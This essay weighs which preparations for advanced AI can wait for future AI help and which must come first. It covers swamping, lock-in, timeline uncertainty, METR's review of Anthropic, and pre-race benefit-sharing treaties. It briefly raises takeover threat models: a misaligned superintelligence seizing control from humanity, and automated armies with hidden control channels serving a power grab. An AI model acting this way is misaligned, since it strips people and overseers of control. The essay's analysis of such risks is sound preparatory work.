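# Preparing for Advanced AI Now or Later: What Can Be Deferred and What Cannot

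## What it means to prepare now or later

Many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over most intellectual work within years or decades, but they disagree about how much preparation should happen beforehand. The technology people are preparing for may also become the best tool for preparing. If AI systems will soon do research, draft laws and plan policy much faster than people can, much of today's preparation could prove unnecessary. But some of it may be useless unless people finish it before those systems exist.

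*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives one example of work that can be deferred and one of work that cannot. Paying chemists to search for candidate drugs by hand makes a real difference only until AI takes over drug discovery. The new systems then produce so many candidates that the earlier ones add almost nothing, an effect called swamping. The work that cannot be deferred is an agreement between the United States and China that whichever first builds an AI far beyond human ability will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both have a reason to sign while neither knows who will win. Afterwards, even a more skilful negotiator would not help much, because the winner would have little reason to sign.

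The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most cognitive work, with large changes to society. Deferral, or punting, means leaving a task until more advanced AI can do it or help with it. The boldest version of the argument for deferral relies on aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work and that reliably does what people mean it to do. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a memo on how AI strategy researchers should choose their topics, relies only on AI somewhat more advanced than today's, which would multiply the amount of research people can do.

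### Replaceability and depreciation

Whether a task is worth doing now depends on two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether later action can do the same job (replaceability). The second is whether work done now will still have value when it is needed, since completed preparations can lose value as circumstances change (depreciation).

Ord's early essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) mixes two different ways that early work can lose value. Ord, a philosopher, imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It might later turn out that AI was not the most serious risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway. He attributes all of this to "nearsightedness", his term for how much less we can tell about a problem, and how to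 solve it, the further off it is. But if mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, it may be good but redundant, whereas if she picked the wrong part of the problem, it would not meet the need even if nobody else had done anything. Ord guesses that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and his estimate combines both kinds of loss.

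It helps to consider the chance of a substitute separately from the risk of staleness, because the two call for different responses even when they reduce a preparation's value by the same amount. Suppose a preparation would be worth 100 units if it were ready when needed, fully working, and without a substitute. A 90 per cent chance that later AI will supply a full substitute cuts the expected value to 10. So does a certainty that nine tenths of the preparation will have gone stale, even if there is no substitute. If both apply, the value falls to 1. These figures exclude any good the work does in the meantime, such as helping patients who fall ill before the new drugs arrive. A likely substitute is a reason to spend the effort on something else, while staleness is a reason to build something more general, keep it up to date, or start nearer the time.

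The answers to the two questions can combine in any of four ways:

- A drug candidate that chemists find by hand is replaceable but keeps its value. A molecule that works today will still work in ten years, and it loses importance only because so many others join it.
- A detailed legal code for living alongside superintelligent agents is replaceable and also loses value. *Which questions can't we punt?* advises postponing such designs, since the work will be easier with AI help and since nobody can say whether that kind of legal regime will matter by then.
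- A treaty on resources in space may be irreplaceable and lasting. One country with a temporary lead could claim those resources for itself and would then have little reason to accept limits, and, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the last significant international agreement on space went nearly 60 years effectively unchanged.
- A power-sharing pact between the two leading AI companies of today may be irreplaceable and still lose its value. The one that pulled ahead would no longer sign, but the companies at the front by 2035 could well be different ones, a possibility that Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, raises as one way in which a late transition would meet a changed world.

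The last case, the pact, is awkward for anyone who infers "do this now" from "this cannot wait", because the pact cannot wait but may also bind the wrong parties. The space treaty is awkward because people disagree about whether it can wait. *Which questions can't we punt?* treats space governance as something that will naturally happen later, when people have far more AI advice to draw on, and would put only modest effort into it today.

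### When later action can replace earlier action

Later action can replace earlier action only if four conditions are all met: capable help exists before the problem must be solved, the measure is still available, whoever is then in control wants to use it, and there is enough time to carry it out.

Whether AI can help with a problem before it arrives depends on the order in which AI abilities appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to disrupt public reasoning might well arrive before AI able to govern such systems competently. They similarly worry that people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or company before superintelligence exists. People can change this order somewhat. Collecting good data on a problem, or breaking it into well-posed questions, could make AI useful on it a few months sooner. People can sometimes delay the problem too. For example, states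 could agree that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, and use the delay to think with better tools.

The window of opportunity for a measure is the period in which it is feasible, after which it becomes impossible or much harder. This window can close years before the problem the measure addresses arises. The phrase has entered public debate through articles such as *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), which reported a warning to that effect from pioneers of the field. For example, machine-learning researchers have bargaining power because AI companies need their labour, so a large enough bloc of them could refuse to work for any company that crossed certain red lines. They will lose most of that influence once AI automates the research, and even excellent AI advice on how to organise a strike would then be of little use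 to them.

A closed window is narrower than lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes so resistant to change that it lasts for a very long time. A country that misses its chance to ban a weapon easily may find another, harder way to limit it. Under lock-in, there is no other way to change the outcome, or no practical one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of settling other stars. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could hold them indefinitely.

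The condition about who is in control concerns whether those people would want to use AI to solve the problem. Suppose a small group has used AI to take over a state. A later, more powerful AI might be able to work out how to restore the old balance of power, but the group controls that AI and would lose power if the balance were restored. The condition can also fail without malice. Officials can already get impartial expert advice, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or personal acquaintance instead. They may treat AI advice the same way, or ignore it because they dislike what it recommends, so deferral can fail even when AI that could help is available and works.

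Lead time is the part of the delay between starting a measure and its taking effect that extra labour cannot shorten much. Treaties take years to negotiate, terms of office run for years, and people need time to learn a subject before they can make good decisions about it. Machines that think faster do not give people more waking hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch by imagining the past century's technological change with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day.

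Differences in lead time can make it sensible to defer some work in a field but start other work early. AI could enormously speed up the search for drug candidates, but drug development also depends on slow, expensive experiments, where progress would be less explosive. Someone who accepts the case against screening molecules by hand might therefore still want to expand testing capacity before AI produces many more candidates. How early such work has to start is less clear. Ord compares deep research to a skyscraper, in which each storey must stand before builders can begin the next, but he is less certain of this factor than of any other, and the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most. This is a reason to start some work early, but it is far from enough to justify starting everything a decade ahead.

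All four conditions have to hold, and that can be doubtful even when each one looks probable. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, since a slow transition would help with several of them at once and a very fast one would hurt several, so the true chance should be somewhat higher than the product. These numbers are only an illustration, since for a given task one condition may be practically certain while another has almost no chance.

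A failed condition also does not show that people should act today. An early measure must be feasible with present knowledge and keep enough of its value over time. If neither early nor later action can do the job, the only useful option may be to change the circumstances, for instance by slowing things down.

### A transition with no sharp start

No line divides "before" advanced AI from "after." Ord compares its approach to hikers climbing a mountain whose upper slopes are in cloud. From the valley, it makes sense for them to plan for the cloud, and they rope themselves together. As they climb, a haze thickens around them, and nobody can name the step at which they entered the cloud. The distinction between before and after is most useful for planning from a distance and becomes least useful during the transition.

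Planners can choose a marker by convention. *Which questions can't we punt?* ends its "early period" a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. Its rough guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers, because a run of modest advances might otherwise never produce a consensus that something serious is happening. Such a marker works only if people can agree on whether it has been reached.

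A case from late 2026 shows how hard that is, since even a threshold set for this purpose left room for argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its main finding, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, with human researchers still in control. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

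Outsiders could not easily settle the matter, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Ball (2026) reports in *Iron Makes Iron* that sceptics complained about the redactions and pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had already argued in September against the idea that AI was about to start improving itself at an ever faster rate. The forecaster Eli Lifland, by contrast, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). In an interview recorded in July, before the METR report, Ord still thought that transformative AI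 was likely a decade away, according to the summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). These people are partly predicting different things, which adds to the confusion.

If work began at the end of 2026 on an institution that takes five years to set up, it would be ready at the end of 2031. That is early enough if the largest changes are ten years away, but too late if they come in 2027. Waiting for the disagreement over timing to be resolved would not help, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the changes arrive, when only crude responses will be possible.

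### The four positions

Some people would act later because they expect the four conditions to be met for nearly everything except making the AI itself trustworthy, so most other preparation can wait for better help. Others, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, insist on acting beforehand because they think at least one condition fails for some of the measures that matter most. *Which questions can't we punt?* sorts tasks by when they are needed, focusing today's effort on decisions that come early in the transition and postponing a question unless there is an active reason to take it up now. A fourth group wants to keep choices open and buy time by slowing the transition, spreading power over the technology widely and keeping the process reversible, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present.

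## The case for acting later

People who would put off most preparation for advanced AI argue that far more capable workers, most of them machines, will be available later, and that people will know much more about the technology by then. Someone can accept one of these reasons without the other. For example, a person who doubts that AI will soon do research on its own can still think it foolish to write rules for machines that nobody has seen.

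### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets out, and then disputes, the boldest argument for acting later. According to this argument, many of the problems that people want to prepare for, such as how to share out resources in space, will arise only after superintelligence exists. If that superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take control from humanity, and no treaty or law prepared beforehand will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems, and it will do so better than any team working today. Either way, preparing for these problems now would be wasted effort, so the only thing worth doing now is alignment, the work of making sure that superintelligence is aligned.

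Someone can accept this argument and still think the other problems are important. They could believe that the division of space matters more than anything else humanity will ever decide, and still choose not to work on it now, because they think important work should go to whoever can do it best and expect that AI will do it much better than people can. The argument only requires AI to be much better than people, not perfect, at the work they would otherwise do today.

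People who favor acting later make an exception for alignment. An aligned superintelligence would presumably be excellent at alignment research, but nobody will have one until researchers have finished the essential part of that work. Defenders of waiting therefore already accept that one task must come early even though AI would eventually do it better. They still have to show that alignment is the only such task, which MacAskill and Moorhouse deny.

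The risk of an AI takeover also reduces the value of other preparation by less than the dilemma implies. If there is a 30 per cent chance that AI takes control, a space treaty that would help only in the other 70 per cent of cases keeps 70 per cent of its value. Only someone nearly certain of a takeover could dismiss the treaty for this reason. A nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should work only on preventing one.

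The dilemma also treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single event that goes either very well or very badly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar forecast in 1951. He expected that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, with the survivors of a catastrophe living in barbarism, or with one world government holding all the major weapons. None of these happened, and conventional forces and diplomacy continued to matter. Superintelligence might well change more than nuclear weapons did, since it could run laboratories and ministries. But if the transition is slow and uneven, some ordinary preparation should keep its value.

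### Swamping

A more modest argument assumes that AI will provide much more labour, even without superintelligence. Suppose 100 people spend five years studying how governments should handle advanced AI, producing 500 person-years of work. AI then raises the field's capacity to 100 times its old level, the threshold that *Which questions can't we punt?* uses to mark the end of the early period. The field can now do the equivalent of 10,000 person-years of work in a year, so it can match the original 500 in about 18 days.

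AI-assisted work would also reduce the value of adding one more researcher today. Research usually has diminishing returns, so suppose, as a rough rule, that the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total amount of work. Added to the 500 person-years, an extra one increases the total by 1/500. After the first year of AI-assisted work, the total is 10,500, so the same extra year increases it by 1/10,500 and is worth 21 times less. *Which questions can't we punt?* doesn't do this calculation but reaches a similar conclusion, that research people add today could be worth orders of magnitude less unless it helps before the new capacity arrives or makes that capacity come sooner or work better.

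MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort supplied by AI would grow about 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued, against about 4 per cent a year for human researchers. They multiply a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running a model of given ability by a 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available to run it. At that rate, AI effort would go from equalling all human research to exceeding it a hundredfold in about 17 months. This extrapolation counts many copies of a model as if they were many researchers.

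The 18-day figure also depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the work can be divided among any number of workers, but a study that follows the same officials for two years takes two years however many analysts there are. The second is that the whole enlarged field works on this question. If it spends only 1 per cent of its capacity there, matching the 500 person-years takes five years again. Drug discovery is lucrative, so AI labour will probably flow to it without much encouragement, but it is less clear who will pay for a hundredfold increase in research on constitutional checks on AI-enabled coups.

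Even opponents of general deferral accept that swamping is a decisive reason to wait in some cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably come late in the transition. They would still have a few people develop expertise in them, in case either affects earlier problems.

### When waiting for a faster machine pays

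Astronomers have analyzed a similar choice. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when a scientist with a long calculation and a fixed budget should delay buying a computer. The paper is lighthearted, but its mathematics is sound. It assumes the version of Moore's law current at the time, in which the computing power that a given sum of money buys doubles every 18 months.

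Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on a machine bought today. If the scientist waits s months, the machine she then buys is 2^(s/18) times as fast. The total time until she has her answer is the wait plus the shortened run:

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting adds a month to T but also shortens the run. When s is zero, T changes with s at a rate of 1 − N × (ln 2)/18, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Waiting reduces the total time only if this rate is negative, which requires N to be greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A job longer than that will finish sooner if its start is delayed, but a 20-month job should start at once.

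Setting the rate of change to zero gives a best delay of 26 × ln(N/26) months, where N is the number of months the job would take on today's machines. After that delay, the job takes 26 months on the machines then on sale. A job of 41.2 months should wait a year, and the answer then arrives about three months earlier than if the scientist had started immediately. A ten-year job should wait about 40 months, and is finished about five and a half years from now. Gottbrath and colleagues note that without a limit on the useful delay, waiting longer would always be better and nobody would get anything done.

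The threshold depends entirely on how fast the tools improve. If they improve 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give for AI research effort, the threshold falls from 26 months to less than four, so a six-month study would be worth postponing. At 4 per cent a year, their figure for human research, the threshold is about 25 years, and almost every project should start now. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on when the faster growth begins.

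The formula also makes assumptions that matter more for AI policy than for astronomy. It includes no deadline, so a result that arrives just after a crisis counts as much as one that arrives just before. It also assigns no value to unfinished work. Until about the 32nd month in the example of the 41.2-month job, the scientist who starts at once has completed more of the calculation than the one who waits, even though she finishes last. If somebody might need a partial answer before then, starting early is the better plan. Many preparations also do good from the first day. A programme that prevents malaria this year saves people who would otherwise die before a vaccine designed by AI in 2033 could help them.

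Computers also get faster regardless of what one astronomer does. With AI, early work such as collecting data can make useful tools available sooner, so the tools may improve more slowly if everyone waits for them.

The astronomers' calculation also assumes that the scientist buys only one machine. If she could start now and move her half-finished calculation to the newest hardware as it appeared, at no extra cost, she would finish the 41.2-month job in about 25 months, compared with 38 for her colleague who waits to buy. She would never gain by waiting. A funder can save money until machines improve, but a researcher cannot save this year's working hours for 2030, and she can adopt each new AI tool in the middle of a project. Waiting therefore makes more sense for a funder with a fixed sum than for a researcher with time available, whose reason to drop a question is that another is more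 urgent.

*Computational Asteroseismology* (2001), a doctoral thesis in astronomy, shows the benefits of both waiting and starting early. It cites the 26-month rule and reports that processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since its purpose-built parallel computer was finished. A new machine with only 16 processors would have matched that computer, taken up less space and cost less. But the older computer had already made the thesis's method practical.

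Waiting can also lose time if progress slows. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting calculation and then warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation, which will fail at some point. By the time of *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022), growth was still high but gradually slowing. Suppose someone with a four-year computing job trusted the 18-month doubling, waited the recommended 16 months and expected to finish 42 months from now. If the doubling time turned out to be 36 months, she would finish after 51 months, three months later than if she had started at once. Anyone who counts on future AI for help takes a similar risk, and should discount that help for the chance that it comes late.

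### Learning before regulating

The second reason to wait is that people will know more. Early work is more likely to address the wrong problem, which is part of what Ord means by "nearsightedness". Laws are a particular worry because they bind people who had no part in the mistake. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give two American examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The federal government also restricted the export of encryption software, proposed that it should have a permanent way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such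 software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, had set out their general view a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. But they expect the change to be gradual enough for people to adapt to it as they did to earlier inventions.

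In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Laboratories develop a capability, such as writing computer code. Companies turn it into products, and early users find out what works. Finally, organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. This is the slowest stage, and he thinks it takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering. When electricity reached factories, owners at first replaced their steam engines with generators and gained little. The large gains came after they had rebuilt the factory around individually powered machines, with new layouts, training and labour laws, which took 40 years.

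His team has also studied why firms use AI less than its abilities would suggest. One reason is reliability. A system that gets 70 per cent of tasks right could succeed on the same 70 per cent every time, so a firm can safely hand it those tasks. Or it could fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. The usual tests give both systems the same score. When the team measured reliability separately, for models that three leading companies had released over about two years, it had risen by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen dramatically.

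These results help explain why adoption has been slow. They are weaker evidence that it will stay slow for decades, because reliability may catch up, as Narayanan himself hopes. Electricity is also an imperfect guide because AI, unlike electric motors, can help a firm redesign its own work. But some delays do not depend on intelligence. Clinical trials of a new treatment often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and Narayanan expects such outside limits to hold back even very capable systems.

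He applies the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and names self-improving AI as a possible cause. Even then, he argues, a laboratory breakthrough would not by itself transform the economy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the framework, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start fits both views, so it may be hard to tell which is right during the years when they would recommend different preparations.

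Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to start now on AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and on better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials. In his slides about the 2025 essay, Narayanan writes that there is work to do to prepare society for catastrophic risks "but we're on track". He advises policymakers to help AI spread and to improve resilience, which is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

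They would put off the use of extraordinary powers. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. In their view, such measures can be acceptable but need a stronger justification. They also doubt that powerful models can be kept out of dangerous hands for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If restrictions delay access by a few months at most, the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to strengthen defences.

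Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers do not have to wait for the slow stages of adoption. A bank may need years to rebuild its procedures around AI, while a criminal can use a new model the day it appears. Gradual adoption therefore gives a labour ministry time to see which jobs are changing before it acts, but it does not give a hospital the same time to secure its network. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend new writing, points out that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument also does not justify delaying laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

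The two reasons for waiting partly conflict. If AI advances so fast that thousands of tireless AI researchers are available in a few years, there may be little time to learn from its effects. If its effects take decades, there is time to learn, but ministries and parliaments may adopt AI slowly and get little of the promised help. Waiting looks best if the research help comes quickly and the disruption comes slowly. That could happen, but only if the people in charge of preparation adopt AI faster than the rest of society.

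### Which projects AI could solve

Advanced AI is most useful for projects held back by a lack of intelligence, so before deferring a project, it makes sense to ask what else it needs. Some goals may need only a new invention, but others also need people to change their habits, legislators to pass a law, or someone to pay for factories and clinics. AI may be much better at producing the invention than at securing the rest.

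Researchers have already developed highly effective HIV drugs, for example, but patients go without them when a government withdraws the funding to deliver them. Better AI could invent an even better drug without solving that problem.

It also matters whether anyone will use AI to oppose the goal. No company defends the malaria parasite, but someone who wants to end factory farming faces companies that will use AI to make their farms cheaper to run and their lobbying more effective. AI might invent a way to grow meat without animals at a fraction of today's price, but investors would have to build the plants and customers would have to want the product, and many people have been reluctant to switch. An aligned AI would not necessarily help animals either, because if it does what its users want, and most of them want cheap chicken, it could help expand the industry.

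AI may still achieve such goals. If it makes people much richer, they may be willing to pay for meat from animals kept in far better conditions, and fast construction could bring down the price of the alternatives within a few years. But anyone who recommends waiting has to explain how AI would overcome the particular obstacles, and its intelligence is an explanation only where the obstacle is intellectual.

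A project can also be worth doing now if it delivers its benefits before AI could make it redundant, such as a campaign that will improve conditions on farms next year. A campaign that would take 20 years is at greater risk of becoming redundant, unless it changes something that shapes how AI is later used, such as public attitudes or the law.

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck objects to a more moderate view, which accepts all this but still cuts the value of every project outside AI by a standard amount, say half. She argues that AI can also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions people make now, and that present work becomes more valuable in those cases. Controls on the ingredients of biological weapons are a plausible example. They add only modest protection while few people know how to make such weapons, but become one of the main barriers left if AI spreads that knowledge.

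Money spent on making AI safe may do far more good than money given to a malaria charity, even if AI leaves the charity as useful as before. But that is a claim about which cause matters most, and it gives no reason to think the charity's work could wait.

### Planning without a date

Both reasons for waiting would be easier to act on if people knew when AI would have truly transformative effects. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that they do not know and will not find out in time. He forecasts when there will be an AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years after the essay's publication.

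The range is this wide partly because well-informed people disagree and no single observer can say who is right. Many forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is well known for predicting early dates, but his forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms, giving 28 per cent to the current term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after and 24 per cent to everything later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would be wrong almost two times in three.

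Ord also thinks the uncertainty does not allow planners to pick whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it will stay quiet just because experts consider that credible too.

People who wait may never learn how much time is left before advanced AI arrives, but they will learn which companies lead, what the systems can do and which laws have failed. Lasting uncertainty about the date is therefore only a partial objection to waiting for better information. Ord agrees that plans tied closely to today's circumstances are unlikely to work well if AI comes late. He concludes that people should hedge against an early arrival while also starting projects that would help only if there is more time. He thinks governments and universities are doing far too little to prepare for an early arrival.

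Ord's second group includes founding a research field, building an organisation, training students and writing a book. Such projects often do worse than quicker ones over three years and much better over ten. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the essay, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments want to hire them. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give more to effective charities, has grown to more than 10,000 members. Ord picked these successes with hindsight, and many new fields and organisations fail, so the examples show how much such projects can achieve but not how often they succeed.

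Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. He no longer thinks this rules out writing another one, because he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A new book therefore starts with 80 per cent of the value it would have without that risk. He also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for AI, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

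The 80 per cent figure is probably too high for some kinds of work, because it accounts only for the risk that the book appears too late. AI could produce better analysis of the same subject well before it transforms the world, in which case the book would add little even if it came out on time. This risk is smaller for the founder of an organisation, who by then will have members and a reputation as well as ideas.

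A more direct argument for concentrating on the earliest arrival dates is that few people are preparing for them, the world will still resemble today's, and the danger may be greatest if AI comes before anyone is ready. Work aimed at an early arrival may also remain useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year project is of little use if AI comes in two. In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the research organisation Forethought accepts that such points are important but thinks they leave out major considerations on the other side. It presents this as a rough note in which it has limited confidence. Ord agrees that safety and governance have fewer people working on them now than they will later, which is also the premise of the swamping argument, and thinks that this sometimes matters more to the value of direct work than the chance of finishing too late.

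## The case that some measures are only possible beforehand

Even people who expect AI to do most research far better than humans may have reason to start some work early. In section 5 of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse look for problems where waiting for AI's help would fail.

### Problems that come before the help

Their main example of a problem that arrives too soon is a seizure of power by people. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom can refuse orders or change sides. AI that did their jobs and always obeyed would remove this check. It would only need to be good enough to guard buildings, watch for dissenters and run a tax office, which does not require superintelligence. A company that builds an automated army might leave itself a hidden way to control it, or an elected leader might turn that army on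 the legislature.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before the danger of AI taking control on its own, because a takeover is easier when AI is helping people who already hold considerable power. Their argument is more convincing about the order of events than about how likely a seizure is. Courts, newspapers and rival agencies would have AI of the same generation unless the plotters had kept the best systems for themselves, so the danger depends on how unequal access to AI is as well as on what AI can do. Still, it seems sensible to settle who may command automated forces before those forces exist, because afterwards their commanders will have a say in the decision.

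### Early rules and slow procedures

Some chances to act come long before the problem does. Governments are now negotiating rules on autonomous weapons and outer space that could still be in force when drone armies and asteroid mines become practical. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar chance with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Technical standards and laws from the internet's early years still shape it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, hardly anyone had worked out equivalent standards and laws for agents, such as rules on who is liable when an agent causes harm, or a standard way for websites to tell whether a visitor is human.

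The internet's early rules may have lasted because people found them good enough. That would be a weaker reason to prepare for advanced AI early than if nobody had been able to change them.

Other measures are slow because people must follow set procedures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay was possibly because the regulator must give the public at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Faster research would not have shortened the notice period, but a legislature could shorten it. Changing such rules in advance takes fewer resources than many other ways to prepare.

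Speed can also make decisions worse. If events in the Cuban missile crisis had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. AI advisers might have given the president better options, but he would still have needed time to understand them.

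MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasize how long it takes to change who is in charge. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their positions for years, and replacing one can take many months. American voters will choose a president in November 2028 who is due to serve until January 2033. If the transition comes during that term, voters will have chosen who governs it before knowing what the job involves. One leader might use superintelligence to benefit everyone and another to keep power, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to favour responsible candidates now, as voters, investors, employees and journalists.

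This is harder to act on than it sounds because people disagree about who is responsible, and most think their own side is. Two hostile parties cannot both win an election, though they could both support a shorter notice period for vaccine meetings. Early efforts may largely cancel out unless they go into something both sides can accept, such as better technical training for whoever wins.

### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

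The United States and China might both want MacAskill and Moorhouse's pact to share the benefits of superintelligence, as long as neither knows who will win. Suppose two rivals are racing for control of everything, and one has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other 20 per cent. They could instead agree that the stronger will get 80 per cent of everything and the weaker 20 per cent, whoever wins. On average, each would get the same amount with or without the agreement, so its appeal depends on how much they value each additional gain.

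For most people, the first fifth of the world's resources would matter far more than the last fifth. We can represent this by letting value be the square root of one's share, so having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0. A guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth about 0.45, and a guaranteed 80 per cent about 0.89. Gambling on winning everything is worth only 0.20 to the weaker rival and 0.80 to the stronger, so both gain by signing.

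Once one rival has won, it loses by sharing. If the stronger rival wins, giving up the agreed fifth reduces the value of its holdings from 1 to 0.89. If the weaker rival wins, the same agreement requires it to give up four-fifths, which reduces the value from 1 to 0.45. An unexpected winner would therefore be more tempted to break the agreement.

The formula also gives the worst terms each side would accept. The stronger rival would take any guaranteed share above 64 per cent, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.80, its chance of winning. The weaker would take anything above 4 per cent. That leaves 32 per cent of the total to bargain over. If the stronger rival's chance of winning is p, the amount left is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², or 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain.

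| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |

Forethought, which published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, returned to this bargain in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1, and each side values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. Both are therefore much more averse to risk than they would be if they valued resources by their square root. At even odds, each would accept as little as 100 guaranteed units, which leaves 98 per cent of the total to bargain over.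 That share falls to about 60 per cent when one side's chance of winning reaches 90 per cent, and to about 9 per cent when it reaches 99 per cent.

How soon the opportunity for a deal disappears therefore depends on what the rivals want. If they value a share at its square root, the favourite stops preferring an even split once its chance of winning passes about 71 per cent. In Forethought's example, the favourite would accept an even split until its chance reaches about 92 per cent, so the two sides could reach a fairly equal agreement quite late in the race.

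Even so, waiting shrinks the average amount left to bargain over. Suppose next year's news will move the favourite's chance from 80 per cent to either 95 or 65, with equal probability. Using square roots again, the amount left would be 9.5 per cent in the first case and 45.5 per cent in the second, an average of 27.5 per cent, compared with 32 per cent today. The Forethought piece proves that in its own example the amount shrinks on average whatever the starting odds. The favourite may still be tempted to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it better terms for signing early.

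The proof assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but real rivals may well disagree. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 per cent of everything. Those demands add up to at least 128 per cent, so no agreement can satisfy both sides.

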